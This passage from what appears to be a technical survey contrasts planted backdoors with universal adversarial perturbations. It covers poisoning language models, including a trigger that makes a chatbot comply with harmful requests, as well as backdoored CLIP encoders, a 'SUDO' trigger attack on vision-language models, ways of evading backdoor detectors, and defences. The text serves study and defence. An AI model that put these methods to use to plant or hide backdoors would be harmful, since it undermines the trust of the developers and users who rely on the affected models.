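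Language models train on so much text that even 0.01% of it would be a lot for an attacker to write. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether it takes more poisoned documents to backdoor a larger model. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each model's training data. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice as much text. They used three random seeds for each combination, for a total of 72 models.

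The backdoor worked with 250 poisoned documents at every model size but not with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the backdoor.

Each poisoned document contained a passage of normal text, the trigger, and then several hundred random tokens, which taught the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured success by the rise in perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. This behaviour is not a misclassification, because the attacker chooses when the model fails but not a particular wrong answer. The 250-document figure therefore does not show how many documents an attacker would need to make a language model label a harmful file "benign".

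In two smaller experiments in the same study, the researchers planted more specific behaviour. In one, the trigger made Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, switch from English to German. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chatbot, to comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger and refuse those that didn't. In both cases, success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. These results and the earlier ones on CLIP make it likely that a backdoor for a chosen label would follow the same pattern, but the number of poisoned examples required could be quite different.

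When Souly and colleagues continued to train Pythia on clean text, the German backdoor slowly became less reliable. How quickly it faded depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the data. An attacker may therefore need more poisoned documents if they appear early in training.

### How other classifiers inherit a backdoor

Classifiers that developers build on a backdoored encoder can inherit its backdoor. For this reason, *Mudjacking* (Liu, Reiter and Gong, 2024) compares a foundation model to an operating system.

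Gu and colleagues had already tested a simple version of this. They took a backdoored detector of American traffic signs, kept its early layers and retrained the rest on clean Swedish signs. Adding the trigger lowered the new network's accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6%, compared with a drop from 72.7% to 70.2% for a network built on a detector without a backdoor. So part of the backdoor survived, but the attacker could not choose which Swedish sign the network reported.

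Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, showed how to keep control of the label. The attacker starts with a clean encoder f, a collection of unlabelled images and one reference picture r of the target class, such as a truck. Fine-tuning then produces a backdoored encoder f′ that minimises

loss = −mean cos(f′(T(x)), f′(r)) − λ₁ cos(f′(r), f(r)) − λ₂ mean cos(f′(x), f(x))

where the means are over the unlabelled images x, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the terms. The first term moves every triggered image towards the truck. The second keeps the truck where it was, so that later classifiers still recognise it, and the third does the same for clean images.

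A developer who later trains a classifier with this encoder teaches it to label embeddings in a certain region as "truck". The attacker hasn't tampered with the developer's data or training, but the encoder maps any image with the trigger to that region, so the classifier labels it "truck". The attacker never needs access to the classifier.

Jia, Liu and Gong applied the method to OpenAI's CLIP encoder, using small pictures from CIFAR-10 because they did not have CLIP's training data. The table shows the results for zero-shot classification, with a white square as the trigger.

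| Task | Target | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Triggered images given the target label, original encoder | Triggered images given the target label, backdoored encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | truck | 94.6% | 92.8% | 10.1% | 99.96% |
| Traffic signs | stop sign | 29.8% | 29.8% | 2.0% | 99.8% |
| House numbers | zero | 11.7% | 11.2% | 53.6% | 100% |

CLIP recognized house numbers hardly better than chance and often answered "zero" even without the attack, so the last row is weak evidence. The other two rows are convincing. The attack also succeeded more than 99% of the time against ordinary classifiers trained on the backdoored encoder's embeddings.

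In tests on a smaller encoder, every term of the loss was necessary. Without the term that keeps the encoder's output for the reference picture stable, the attack's success rate fell from 99.7% to 59%. Without the term for clean images, the success rate fell to 9%, and accuracy on clean images fell from 76% to 50%.

The attack's success also depends on the reference picture. Of three photographs of trucks, one gave a success rate of 99.7%, while the others gave 12% and 0.2% because the later classifier did not recognise them as trucks. An attacker can avoid this problem by using several pictures at once, which gave a success rate of 99.2%. The attacker can also plant several backdoors together. With three different coloured squares as triggers for "airplane", "horse" and "truck", each backdoor succeeded more than 99% of the time.

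### Surviving a change of prompt

A language model can perform many tasks, and the attacker doesn't know how a user will word the instructions. A backdoor that targets film review classification is of little use if it works with only one prompt. In *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models*, Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) therefore require a backdoor to work with any reasonable prompt for the target task. In addition to the usual two conditions, they require the model to perform other tasks as well as it did before.

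They fine-tuned three open models on a mixture of clean and triggered examples, all in one prompt format. The trigger was a randomly chosen token, and a penalty kept the new weights close to the original ones. They then tested the models with formats and label words that were not in the fine-tuning data. The table shows how often triggered texts received the attacker's label, excluding texts that already belonged to that class.

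| Task | 1.3 billion parameters | 2.7 billion | 6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 labels | 48% | 99% | 100% |
| News topics, 4 labels | 62% | 90% | 59% |
| Types of question, 6 labels | 59% | 37% | 100% |
| Subjects of documents, 14 labels | 2% | 9% | 81% |

Kandpal and colleagues tested the backdoor on film reviews with 12 new prompts, and in the largest model it succeeded more than 90% of the time with each prompt. Some prompts asked for "good" or "bad", others for "yes" or "no", or for 0 or 5 stars. The attacker's label was "negative", so the attack succeeded only if the model answered "bad", "no" or "0", depending on the prompt. The trigger had apparently become linked to the idea of a negative review, not just to one word.

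Prompts that gave higher accuracy on clean reviews also tended to make the backdoor more reliable. A user who tries several prompts and keeps the most accurate one may therefore strengthen the backdoor by accident.

Preserving the model's performance on other tasks was harder. Planting the film-review backdoor in the largest model cut its score for translating German into English from 28.5 to 11.8 on BLEU, a measure of similarity to human translations. A user who tried the model on translation would probably notice. The advantage of larger models is uncertain, since the largest did worse than the middle one on news topics, and all three are far smaller than current commercial models.

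### Choosing the target later

Most backdoors have one target output, which the attacker fixes during training. Some follow a rule instead. For example, Gu and colleagues trained a network to add one to any digit that carried the trigger, so it classified a 3 as a 4. With either kind, the attacker cannot choose a different output after training, such as making the network classify that 3 as a 9.

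Doan, Lao and Li (2022), in *Marksman Backdoor*, remove this restriction. Their condition is

f′(T(c, x)) = c, for every class c and every input x

The trigger now depends on both the image and the class that the attacker wants. Planting a separate patch for every class would be simpler, but Doan and colleagues found that this either reduced clean accuracy noticeably or made the attack unreliable. They instead train a second network, g, which takes an image and a class and produces a faint pattern:

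T(c, x) = x + g(c, x), with ‖g(c, x)‖∞ ≤ 0.05

The limit of 0.05 is about 13/255 of the brightness range. Training alternates between the two networks. The classifier learns to label clean images correctly and to output the attacker's chosen class when an image carries a pattern, and the generator learns patterns that trigger this response more easily. To keep training stable, the generator's patterns change only once per pass through the data.

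Doan and colleagues report a 100% success rate in several experiments. The experiments used small image classifiers with at most a few hundred classes, and the attacker needs full control over training, so the results do not show that someone could plant such a flexible backdoor in CLIP by posting images online. The attacker also computes a new perturbation for each image, which makes the backdoor look more like an ordinary adversarial attack. Some of these perturbations might fool a classifier that has no backdoor.

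### Concepts as triggers

A trigger can be any property of the input, so the attacker does not have to add anything to the input. Kandpal and colleagues mention an earlier attack in which the trigger was the linguistic style of a text. The words in such a text can all be ordinary, and no single word activates the backdoor.

The trigger for a backdoor in an image model can be an ordinary part of the scene. Suppose an attacker poisons CLIP's training data with photographs of animals behind wire mesh, paired with captions about hens. The model might then label a squirrel monkey "hen" because it is behind mesh. Nobody has altered the photograph, so inspecting it for a suspicious patch would reveal nothing.

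A concept trigger can expose the backdoor, because innocent photographs may contain the concept too. If wire mesh is common in the user's test images, the backdoor will cause errors that the user can see. A rare concept, or an unusual combination of common ones, would be safer for the attacker but might be harder to find in the pictures the attacker wants misclassified.

### What a backdoor leaves inside the model

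In the digit classifiers that Gu and colleagues attacked, some filters in the first layer responded specifically to the trigger. They found no such filters in the traffic sign detector, perhaps because the stickers appeared at many sizes and angles. But in the detector's last convolutional layer, three groups of neurons became active only when the trigger was present. The same neurons still responded to the trigger after retraining on Swedish signs, which explains why part of the backdoor survived. These networks are small, and a backdoor in a larger model may not have neurons that respond only to the trigger.

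In CLIP, the backdoor is visible in the embeddings. Carlini and Terzis found that two unrelated images normally had a cosine similarity of about 0.1, but that this rose to 0.78 when both carried the trigger, which means that triggered images share a direction. If many embeddings of length 1 have an average similarity of s with one another, their average similarity to their mean direction is √s. This is 0.88 for triggered images and 0.32 for ordinary ones. The trigger replaces most of what distinguishes one image from another with a component that they all share. *BadEncoder* creates this structure deliberately, since its loss moves every triggered image towards the same reference image.

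### Changing the weights directly

An attacker who finds the neurons that respond to a trigger can strengthen the backdoor without any more training. Gu and colleagues multiplied the incoming weights of those neurons in the American detector by 20 before retraining it on Swedish signs. The Swedish network's accuracy on triggered images fell from 61.6% to 45.1%. Its accuracy on clean images also fell, from 74.9% to 68.3%, which made the stronger backdoor easier to notice.

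In a language model, the change can be even smaller. Kandpal and colleagues describe earlier work that planted a backdoor by altering the embedding of a single token. A language model looks up each input token's embedding in a table. If the model uses this table only for input, changing one token's row leaves its behavior exactly the same on inputs without that token.

An attacker who can tamper with the computer's memory can also change the weights after the developer has checked and installed the model. A model that stores its weights as 8-bit integers holds the number 7 as 00000111, and flipping the first bit turns it into −121. A random flip may do nothing or just damage the model. To get a chosen answer, the attacker has to find a set of bits that, when flipped, make the model give the target answer to inputs containing the trigger without changing its other answers. This normally requires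 a copy of the weights and some inputs to test them on.

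## What separates a planted backdoor from a perturbation found in a clean model?

An attacker can use either a backdoor trigger or a targeted universal perturbation to make a model answer "hen" for photographs of monkeys, trucks and streets. The altered pictures and the answers alone do not reveal which of the two is at work. The differences lie in how the attacker obtained the pattern:

| | Planted backdoor | Targeted universal perturbation |
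|---|---|---|
| When the attacker acts | Before the model goes into use, and again when adding the trigger | Only after training |
| Access needed | Training data, the training process or the weights | The model, its answers or a surrogate |
| Who chooses the pattern | The attacker, almost freely | A search, limited by what the model has learned |
| Weights | Changed | Unchanged |
| How long the effect lasts | Until someone repairs or replaces the model, and models built on it may inherit it | As long as the pattern is on the input and the model keeps the weakness |

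A backdoor attacker can pick almost any pattern because training creates the link between the pattern and the target class. A universal perturbation has to exploit something the model already associates with the target class, so the attacker must search for it and accept whatever the search finds.

### Trying the pattern on a clean copy

This suggests a test. Take the same pattern and try it on a clean copy, which is a model of the same design trained without the attacker's interference. If f is the clean copy, T adds the pattern and t is the target, a planted trigger should meet a third condition in addition to the two that define a backdoor:

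f(T(x)) ≠ t, for nearly every input x that does not belong to class t

Suppose someone runs the test on 1,000 photographs, none of which shows a hen. The numbers here are invented:

| Pattern | "Hen" answers from the clean copy | "Hen" answers from the suspect model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| White square | 10 | 980 |
| Universal perturbation | 700 | 710 |
| Pattern optimised first, then used in training | 600 | 990 |

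The white square is a planted trigger, since it has almost no effect on the clean copy. The universal perturbation works about equally well on both models, so tampering with the suspect model gained the attacker very little. The optimised pattern exploits a natural weakness that already makes the clean copy misclassify 600 of the 1,000 photographs, and backdoor training added 390 more. The backdoor therefore accounts for only part of that attack's 99% success rate.

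The result without any pattern is a baseline, because a clean model may be biased towards the target anyway, as the original CLIP encoder was towards "zero" for house numbers.

A pattern that an attacker computed on the suspect model can fail on a clean copy without being a planted trigger, because it may exploit a quirk of the suspect model's random starting weights that the clean copy doesn't share. Testing several clean copies doesn't solve this problem, since all of them may lack the quirk. A better check is to run the same search from scratch on a clean copy. If it finds an equally faint pattern that works equally well, the suspect model is no weaker than a clean one.

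The test also requires the pattern and a clean copy, and someone who downloads a model usually has neither. It is most useful to researchers, who know their own trigger and can check whether their attack planted anything.

### Published triggers that already worked

Wang and Zhao (2025), in *BackWeak*, ran this check on attacks against knowledge distillation, where a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The attacker publishes a backdoored teacher and hopes that students will inherit the backdoor. ADBA, an earlier attack of this kind, computes its trigger in much the same way as a targeted universal perturbation. The table compares ADBA with Wang and Zhao's own attack, BackWeak. ImageNet-50 is a set of 50 ImageNet classes.

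| Attack and data | Trigger success, clean teacher | Trigger success, backdoored teacher | Accuracy, clean teacher | Accuracy, backdoored teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADBA, CIFAR-10 | 94.4% | 97.6% | 90.6% | 73.8% |
| BackWeak, CIFAR-10 | 4.9% | 99.97% | 90.6% | 88.0% |
| ADBA, ImageNet-50 | 1.2% | 90.1% | 74.1% | 27.3% |
| BackWeak, ImageNet-50 | 5.8% | 99.9% | 74.1% | 71.7% |

On CIFAR-10, planting the ADBA backdoor in the teacher raised the trigger's success rate by 3 points but lowered accuracy by 17 points. In MobileNet students trained with the standard distillation method, the trigger even worked slightly better without the backdoor, succeeding on 95.6% of images when the teacher was clean and 91.6% when it was backdoored.

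On ImageNet-50, the ADBA trigger had almost no effect on the clean teacher, so training must have planted the behaviour, but that training also ruined the model. Wang and Zhao attribute the difference to the larger images. Their results show that an apparently successful backdoor can come almost entirely from a weakness the clean model already had. They are weaker evidence about the original ADBA, because its code is not public and Wang and Zhao tested their own version, with a tight limit on the trigger's strength.

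BackWeak makes a trigger that is weak on a clean model. It starts with a similar search but stops pushing the pattern towards the target whenever it succeeds on more than 5% of images. The attacker then fine-tunes the teacher with a learning rate a hundred times smaller than normal. On CIFAR-10, the MobileNet student inherited the backdoor despite training only on clean images, and the trigger succeeded 97.5% of the time. A plain white 5 × 5 pixel patch also worked. It raised the clean teacher's average probability for the target by only 0.6 points, but succeeded 98.5% of the time on the backdoored teacher and 75% to 91% of the time on students, depending on the distillation method.

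An attacker can also combine a planted trigger with a natural weakness. On ImageNet-50, Wang and Zhao loosened the limits so that the trigger succeeded on 22% of images in the clean teacher, up from 7%. Its success rate in students under the standard method then rose from 43% to 89%. Training has less to add when a pattern already pushes a clean model towards the target, so the difference between a planted trigger and a natural weakness is one of degree.

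Another attack, SCAR, aims to plant a backdoor that is inactive in the teacher and appears only in the student. Wang and Zhao tested a simplified version on CIFAR-10. With a perturbation budget of 24/255, it succeeded on 61% to 69% of images in students, but its trigger already raised a clean teacher's probability for the target by 88 percentage points. At 8/255, success in students was below 5%. Their explanation is that SCAR trains the teacher to ignore a strong universal perturbation, and the students do not inherit this protection. If that is right, the students have an ordinary weakness and only the teacher is unusual. However, the simplified version leaves out SCAR's simulated student, so the full attack may plant more of a backdoor than this one did.

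### Is a "test-time backdoor" a backdoor?

*Test-Time Backdoor Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Lu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes AnyDoor, an attack on vision-language models that leaves the training data and weights unchanged. The attacker adds a universal perturbation to the image and a trigger word to the question. With the perturbation alone, the model is meant to answer normally. If the question also contains the trigger word "SUDO", the model is meant to output a sentence the attacker has chosen, in this case a threat to destroy the world.

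The two requirements are

M(A(V), Q) = M(V, Q)

M(A(V), T(Q)) = t

where M is the model, V the image, Q the question, A adds the perturbation, T adds the trigger word and t is the chosen sentence. The search adds up a loss for each requirement and minimises the total over a set of images and questions. This needs full access to the model. If a defender finds out the trigger word, the attacker can compute a new perturbation for a different one.

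On LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters, a visible border 6 pixels wide, computed on 40 image-question pairs, produced the exact target sentence for 89.5% of 200 new pairs. Using 200 training pairs raised the rate to 96.5%. A fainter pattern over the whole image, with a perturbation budget of 32/255 and 40 training pairs, succeeded 52.5% of the time. Success also depended on the wording of the trigger and target. Ten random combinations averaged 65%, and a target written as a computer command to delete an account appeared 46.5% of the time.

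The attack was less effective at staying hidden. Without the trigger word, LLaVA's answers had a BLEU score of about 45 when compared with its original answers; identical texts score 100. Some of that gap may be harmless rewording, but BLIP-2, which gives very short answers, repeated its original answer exactly only 60.5% of the time. Lower-case "sudo" also activated the border made for "SUDO" in 59.5% of cases, so the attack did not always require an exact match.

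Lu and colleagues call this a backdoor because the attacker sets it up first and activates it later. In their example, someone sticks the pattern onto a robot's camera, and the robot behaves normally for days until a person says the trigger word. An ordinary adversarial image takes effect as soon as the model receives it.

The name fits the robot better than the model. If g(V, Q) = M(A(V), Q) describes the camera and model together, g meets both conditions for a backdoor: it gives normal answers to normal questions and the chosen answer to any question with the trigger. But M is an untouched model. Every copy of LLaVA with the same weights would react to the pattern in the same way, and the effect would end as soon as someone peeled the sticker off. AnyDoor is therefore a universal perturbation that depends on a second input. The distinction matters for an investigation, because a scan of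 the weights for signs of tampering would find nothing, while cleaning the lens would solve the problem. (Lu and colleagues describe the camera scenario as mainly conceptual. Their experiments used digital images and video frames.)

### Planted triggers against universal perturbations

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, compared a backdoor trigger with a perturbation found in a clean model, using the same target and budget (8/255) for both. Their attack, BadVision, plants a backdoor in an image encoder so that it represents any picture with the trigger much like one target picture, a cat lying on a carpet.

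The attacker first leaves the encoder unchanged and searches for a universal perturbation that moves the embeddings of many images towards the cat's embedding. The attacker then uses this perturbation as a fixed trigger and fine-tunes the encoder so that the embeddings of triggered images move the rest of the way, while clean images keep their original embeddings. Because the trigger already moves embeddings towards the target, the weights need only small changes.

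Liu and Zhang tested the encoders inside two vision-language models, using 10,000 images from five collections. An attack succeeded if the caption contained the main idea of the target picture. The ranges cover the five collections:

| Attack | CLIP encoder, in LLaVA-1.5 | EVA encoder, in MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Universal perturbation on the clean encoder | 10–53% | 0–3% |
| BadEncoder, adapted | 0–4% | 99–100% |
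| BadVision | 100% | 98–99% |

BadEncoder succeeded almost every time when CLIP was used as a classifier. It probably failed on LLaVA because the task is harder. LLaVA reads a long series of vectors from the encoder instead of one summary vector. BadEncoder also damaged CLIP so badly that LLaVA performed poorly on clean images.

For CLIP, the average cosine similarity with the target was 0.29 for clean images, about 0.56 with the universal perturbation and 0.85 with BadVision. The perturbation therefore produced about half the increase that the backdoor did. BadVision's first stage has much the same goal as that perturbation, so its trigger would probably have some effect on a clean CLIP encoder too. Planting the backdoor made success reliable. The backdoor also carried over to the larger LLaVA-1.5, with 13 billion parameters, without further training, and still worked about 94% of the time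 after fine-tuning on 30,000 clean images.

Liu and Zhang conclude from the comparison that adversarial attacks are ineffective when one faint pattern must work on every image. Later attacks show that this is too general. TarVRoM-Attack and UnivIntruder each steered GPT-4o in more than half of attempts without access to it, whereas Liu and Zhang computed their perturbation on the victim's own encoder. But both later attacks used twice the perturbation budget and loose scoring rules. Neither shows that a universal perturbation would match BadVision at 8/255, so planting a backdoor still has the advantage under those conditions.

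*CUBA* (2025), which proposes another type of backdoor attack, claims instead that the effects of universal perturbations are unpredictable. This is true of untargeted perturbations. For a targeted one, the attacker chooses the label before searching for the perturbation, and the only uncertainty is which images it will fail to make the model misclassify as that label.

### Other inputs that reach the same label

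A backdoor attacker may be able to choose almost any trigger, but Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* that removing the chosen trigger does not remove the backdoor. In their account, training creates a region in the model's internal representation that leads to the target label, and the original trigger is only one of many ways to reach it.

To look for others, they first estimate the direction in which the trigger moves an image. Let φ(x) be the list of numbers that the network passes to its last layer. Then

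d = mean of φ(T(x)) − mean of φ(x), scaled to length 1

On CIFAR-10, moving the representations of clean images along d raised the average probability of the target from about 7% to 90% after 60% of the trigger's usual distance, and to nearly 100% after the full distance. The attack then searches for a perturbation δ that maximises

−loss(f(x + δ), t) + β · (φ(x + δ) · d)

The first term rewards the target label, the second rewards movement along d, and β sets the balance between them. The search produces a separate perturbation for each image.

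The researchers planted four kinds of backdoor in small CIFAR-10 classifiers, then repaired the models with BAN and NAD, two existing methods that fine-tune them to suppress the backdoor. The ranges cover the four backdoors. Random guessing would pick the target class about 10% of the time.

| Repair method | Original trigger after repair | New perturbations after repair |
|---|---|---|
| BAN | 9–21% | 74–87% |
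| NAD | 8–10% | 63–85% |

Both repairs appear to have worked if only the original trigger is tested. The new perturbations can still steer the repaired models to the attacker's label, but this doesn't show that they use the backdoor, because ordinary targeted PGD can also steer classifiers that nobody has tampered with. On one of the backdoored classifiers, PGD without the extra term succeeded 99.9% of the time at a budget of 32/255, about the same as the guided attack (99.8%).

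Abad and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary PGD may reach the label by a path unrelated to the backdoor, and they added the second term to rule this out. It is doubtful that the term does so, because moving along d strongly raises the target's score, and almost any successful attack on that label is therefore likely to move partly along d. The clean-copy test would help, but the paper reports it only for the original triggers, which did no better than chance on clean models, and not for the guided attack. If the guided attack also succeeded on 80% of images in a clean classifier, the repaired models would be no more vulnerable to it than a normal model.

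In another of their experiments, untargeted PGD on the backdoored classifiers seldom produced the backdoor's target label, and in one case did so for only 1% of images. For most clean images, the boundary of some other label was closer than the backdoor region. A defender who studies only untargeted errors could therefore miss the backdoor.

In *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) had earlier found alternative triggers that anyone could reuse. They computed adversarial examples for a smoothed version of a poisoned classifier, which combines the classifier's predictions on many copies of an image after adding noise to each copy and then removing it. The perturbations contained visible shapes and colours related to the backdoor. A person then cropped out a patch or picked a colour and pasted it onto other pictures, which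 often produced the target label. This required neither the original trigger nor the training data. A patch that works on many pictures is better evidence of a shared shortcut than a new perturbation for each picture. It also means that anyone with a copy of a poisoned classifier may be able to exploit it, not just the attacker who poisoned it.

Clean models have such shortcuts too. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 models from the internet for weaknesses that resemble known types of backdoor, and reported 315 of them. Researchers often call these natural backdoors. An example from text is the word "nobody", which made a language model label nearly every entailment as a contradiction. The term stretches the definition of a backdoor, since no one planted these behaviours, but a user faces much the same risk.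 The attacker can't freely choose the trigger and the target, though, and has to use associations that the training data happened to create.

### Searching for an unknown trigger

A user who suspects a backdoor normally doesn't know the trigger. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) looks for one by solving almost the same problem as an attacker who wants a universal perturbation. For each label t, it searches for a pattern Δ and a mask m that turn clean images into that label:

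minimise over m and Δ: mean loss(f((1 − m) · x + m · Δ), t) + λ · |m|

The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. At 0 the pixel keeps its original colour, and at 1 it takes the colour of the pattern. Since |m| is the sum of the mask's values, the second term penalises patterns that cover more of the image, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Universal perturbations usually limit how much each pixel may change, whereas this search limits the area changed.

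The idea is that turning every picture into a hen should normally take a large change, but a planted shortcut makes a small one enough. Suppose a model has five labels and the search finds masks of these sizes:

| Label | Model with a backdoor | Clean model |
|---|---|---|
| hen | 20 | 35 |
| monkey | 80 | 80 |
| dog | 95 | 95 |
| truck | 100 | 100 |
| ship | 110 | 110 |

Neural Cleanse divides each mask size's distance from the median by the typical distance. In both models, the median size is 95 and the median distance from it is 15, which the method multiplies by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation, giving 22.2. In the backdoored model, the mask size for "hen" is 75 from the median, so its anomaly score is 75 ÷ 22.2 = 3.4. Neural Cleanse reports a backdoor if a label with a small mask scores above 2.

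But "hen" also gets a score of 2.7 in the clean model. Perhaps a small red comb is enough to make that model answer "hen", because combs appeared in nearly every training picture of a hen and in no others. The search finds small patterns that work, but it doesn't show how the model came to respond to them. An unusually easy label is therefore a reason for suspicion but doesn't prove that somebody tampered with the model. A developer may want to remove the weakness either way, but accusing a supplier of sabotage requires other evidence, such as poisoned examples in the training data.

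The method can also miss real backdoors. A faint trigger spread over the whole picture changes each pixel slightly but may need a large mask, so the label it targets may not stand out. Tao and colleagues report that scanners built for planted backdoors found at most 65 of the 315 natural backdoors, which suggests that such searches miss many working patterns, both planted and natural.

Because an image encoder has no list of labels to go through, DECREE, a detector for encoders, looks for a small pattern that makes the embeddings of different images alike. Liu and Zhang designed BadVision to pass this check. While planting the backdoor, they repeatedly searched for other patterns that bring embeddings together, and trained the encoder to respond to them as the clean encoder would. A DECREE score below 0.1 counts as a sign of a backdoor. The backdoored CLIP encoder scored 0.220, and the clean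 one scored 0.223.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better searches might close some of these gaps, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that no practical test can detect certain backdoors. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* considers a user who pays someone else to train a classifier, and gives two constructions with different guarantees.

The first uses digital signatures, which verify who issued a message. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but forging one without the secret key would take an impractical amount of computation. The attacker adds a signature check to an ordinary classifier. If small details of the input contain a valid signature, the modified classifier gives the attacker's answer; otherwise, it gives the original classifier's answer. To activate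 the backdoor, the attacker slightly changes an input so that it carries a valid signature.

A backdoor that checks inputs for a digital signature can be added to any classifier. A tester who can only submit inputs and observe outputs cannot feasibly find an input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ, because that would require forging a signature. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. Sun and colleagues' finding that outsiders can exploit a poisoned classifier therefore applies to the ordinary poisoning they studied, but not to every possible backdoor. Neural Cleanse would not find this backdoor, since no single patch activates it. However, the guarantee covers only testers who cannot look inside the classifier, and someone who reads the program may notice the signature check.

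The second construction hides the backdoor even from a tester who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a simpler type of model that computes many random features of the input and learns only how to weight them. The attacker trains the model honestly on the user's data but draws the random features from a specially constructed distribution. Telling these features from truly random ones would require solving a problem called continuous learning with errors, which cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. A related construction covers networks with one hidden layer of random units and relies on the assumed hardness of a different problem.

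By planting a backdoor, the attacker can therefore produce a classifier whose answer can be altered by a small change to any input, but which no efficient test can distinguish from one that resists adversarial examples. Even a user with full access to the weights could not confirm that such a classifier is robust. The theorem applies to users who have no triggered input. Someone who had captured one could still expose the signature backdoor with the clean-copy test, because the original classifier would normally ignore the signature.

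These results depend on cryptographic assumptions and on an attacker who controls the training process or the finished model. The guarantee against testers who can see the weights covers only models with random features, whereas CLIP and current language models learn all their layers from data. The proof does not show that an attacker could plant an undetectable backdoor in such a model by posting pictures online, and it does not rule out detecting the simpler backdoors researchers have planted so far.

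## Which defences work, and against which of the two threats?

Adversarial training, training a model on attacked inputs, is the best-tested defence against perturbations. It lowers the model's accuracy and makes attacks succeed less often, but doesn't stop them. Several methods can remove known kinds of backdoor from models like CLIP. A defence against one threat sometimes helps against the other, but it can also have no effect or make the model more vulnerable to it.

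### Adversarial training as a contest

Adversarial training solves two problems at once:

minimise over θ: mean over (x, y) of [maximum over δ of loss(f_θ(x + δ), y)], with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here θ stands for the model's weights and y for the correct label. The inner maximum is an untargeted attack, usually PGD, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. For each batch of images, PGD finds the perturbations that raise the current model's loss the most, and training then adjusts the weights so that the model labels the perturbed images correctly. PGD computes the next attack on the adjusted model, so the model cannot simply learn to recognise one fixed set of patterns. With ten steps of PGD, each training step takes about eleven times as much computation as usual.

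The attack used in training is untargeted, but the protection also covers targeted attacks, because if no change within the budget can make the model mislabel the monkey, none can make it choose the label "hen".

Xu and Tang tested their universal attack, UnivIntruder, on 13 public CIFAR-10 defences that all rely on adversarial training. The attack succeeds on more than 90% of images against ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers.

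| Type of defence | Models | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success | Accuracy on attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 4 | 89–96% | 23–30% | 58–62% |
| With a specially designed network | 3 | 89–93% | 16–24% | 61–64% |
| With the model's own labels for attacked images | 3 | 84–90% | 15–26% | 56–63% |
| Several models combined | 3 | 86–95% | 20–30% | 59% |

The four models that resisted best all had a clean accuracy below 90%, while the three that resisted worst were all above 93%. Some of the more accurate models also needed extra training images, often millions. The defences were better at preventing the attacker's chosen label than at preserving the correct one. For example, one model gave the attacker's label to 16% of the altered images and other wrong labels to about 20%.

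The adversarially trained models had trained against pixel changes of up to 8/255, whereas UnivIntruder's main tests on CIFAR-10 allowed 32/255, so the protection extended well beyond the range used in training. But Xu and Tang computed their pattern on CLIP, and an attacker with the defended model's own gradients would probably do better.

### Robust image encoders

CLIP has no fixed list of labels, so developers have to choose what the attacked image should still match. As *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) explains, TeCoA uses class names. It fine-tunes the image encoder so that an attacked photograph of a monkey still matches "a photo of a monkey" better than the other labels. FARE needs no labels and instead solves

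minimise over E′: mean over x of [maximum over δ of ‖E_I(x) − E′(x + δ)‖²], with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where E_I is the original encoder and E′ the new one. The new encoder learns to give an attacked image the embedding that the original encoder gave the clean image.

This difference matters when the encoder is part of a vision-language model, because the language model has learned to interpret the original embeddings. According to *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), TeCoA works poorly on classification tasks outside its fine-tuning data and makes vision-language models worse, while FARE can replace the original encoder with little loss on clean images.

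These defences still reduce accuracy on clean images. On one benchmark in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a model with the ordinary CLIP encoder scored 75.5 on clean images and 28.4 under attack at a budget of 4/255. With FARE, the scores were 67.1 and 40.9. An encoder from AdvXL, which does adversarial training on a much larger scale, scored 72.4 and 57.8, so better protection does not always mean a greater loss of clean accuracy. These scores measure correct answers, not how often an attacker could make the model give a chosen answer.

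Most attacks on closed models also use a larger perturbation budget than these defences were trained against. *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?* (2026) tests targeted attacks on CLIP, TeCoA and FARE, using a TeCoA encoder trained at 1/255 and a FARE encoder trained at 4/255. An encoder that resists attacks at those budgets may not resist them at 16/255.

Newer methods change what the encoder learns from. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* guides training with better descriptions than bare class names. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) found that attacks computed against simple labels may fail when richer descriptions replace those labels, which makes the attacks poor training material. It therefore trains on attacks computed against the richer descriptions, which reportedly improves robustness across 16 datasets. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in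 Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains one encoder to match text and another to keep its embeddings stable, lets each learn from the other, and then merges their weights.

### Cleaning the input

A developer can also process every image before it reaches the model, without changing the model. This aims to destroy the perturbation while preserving the picture's content.

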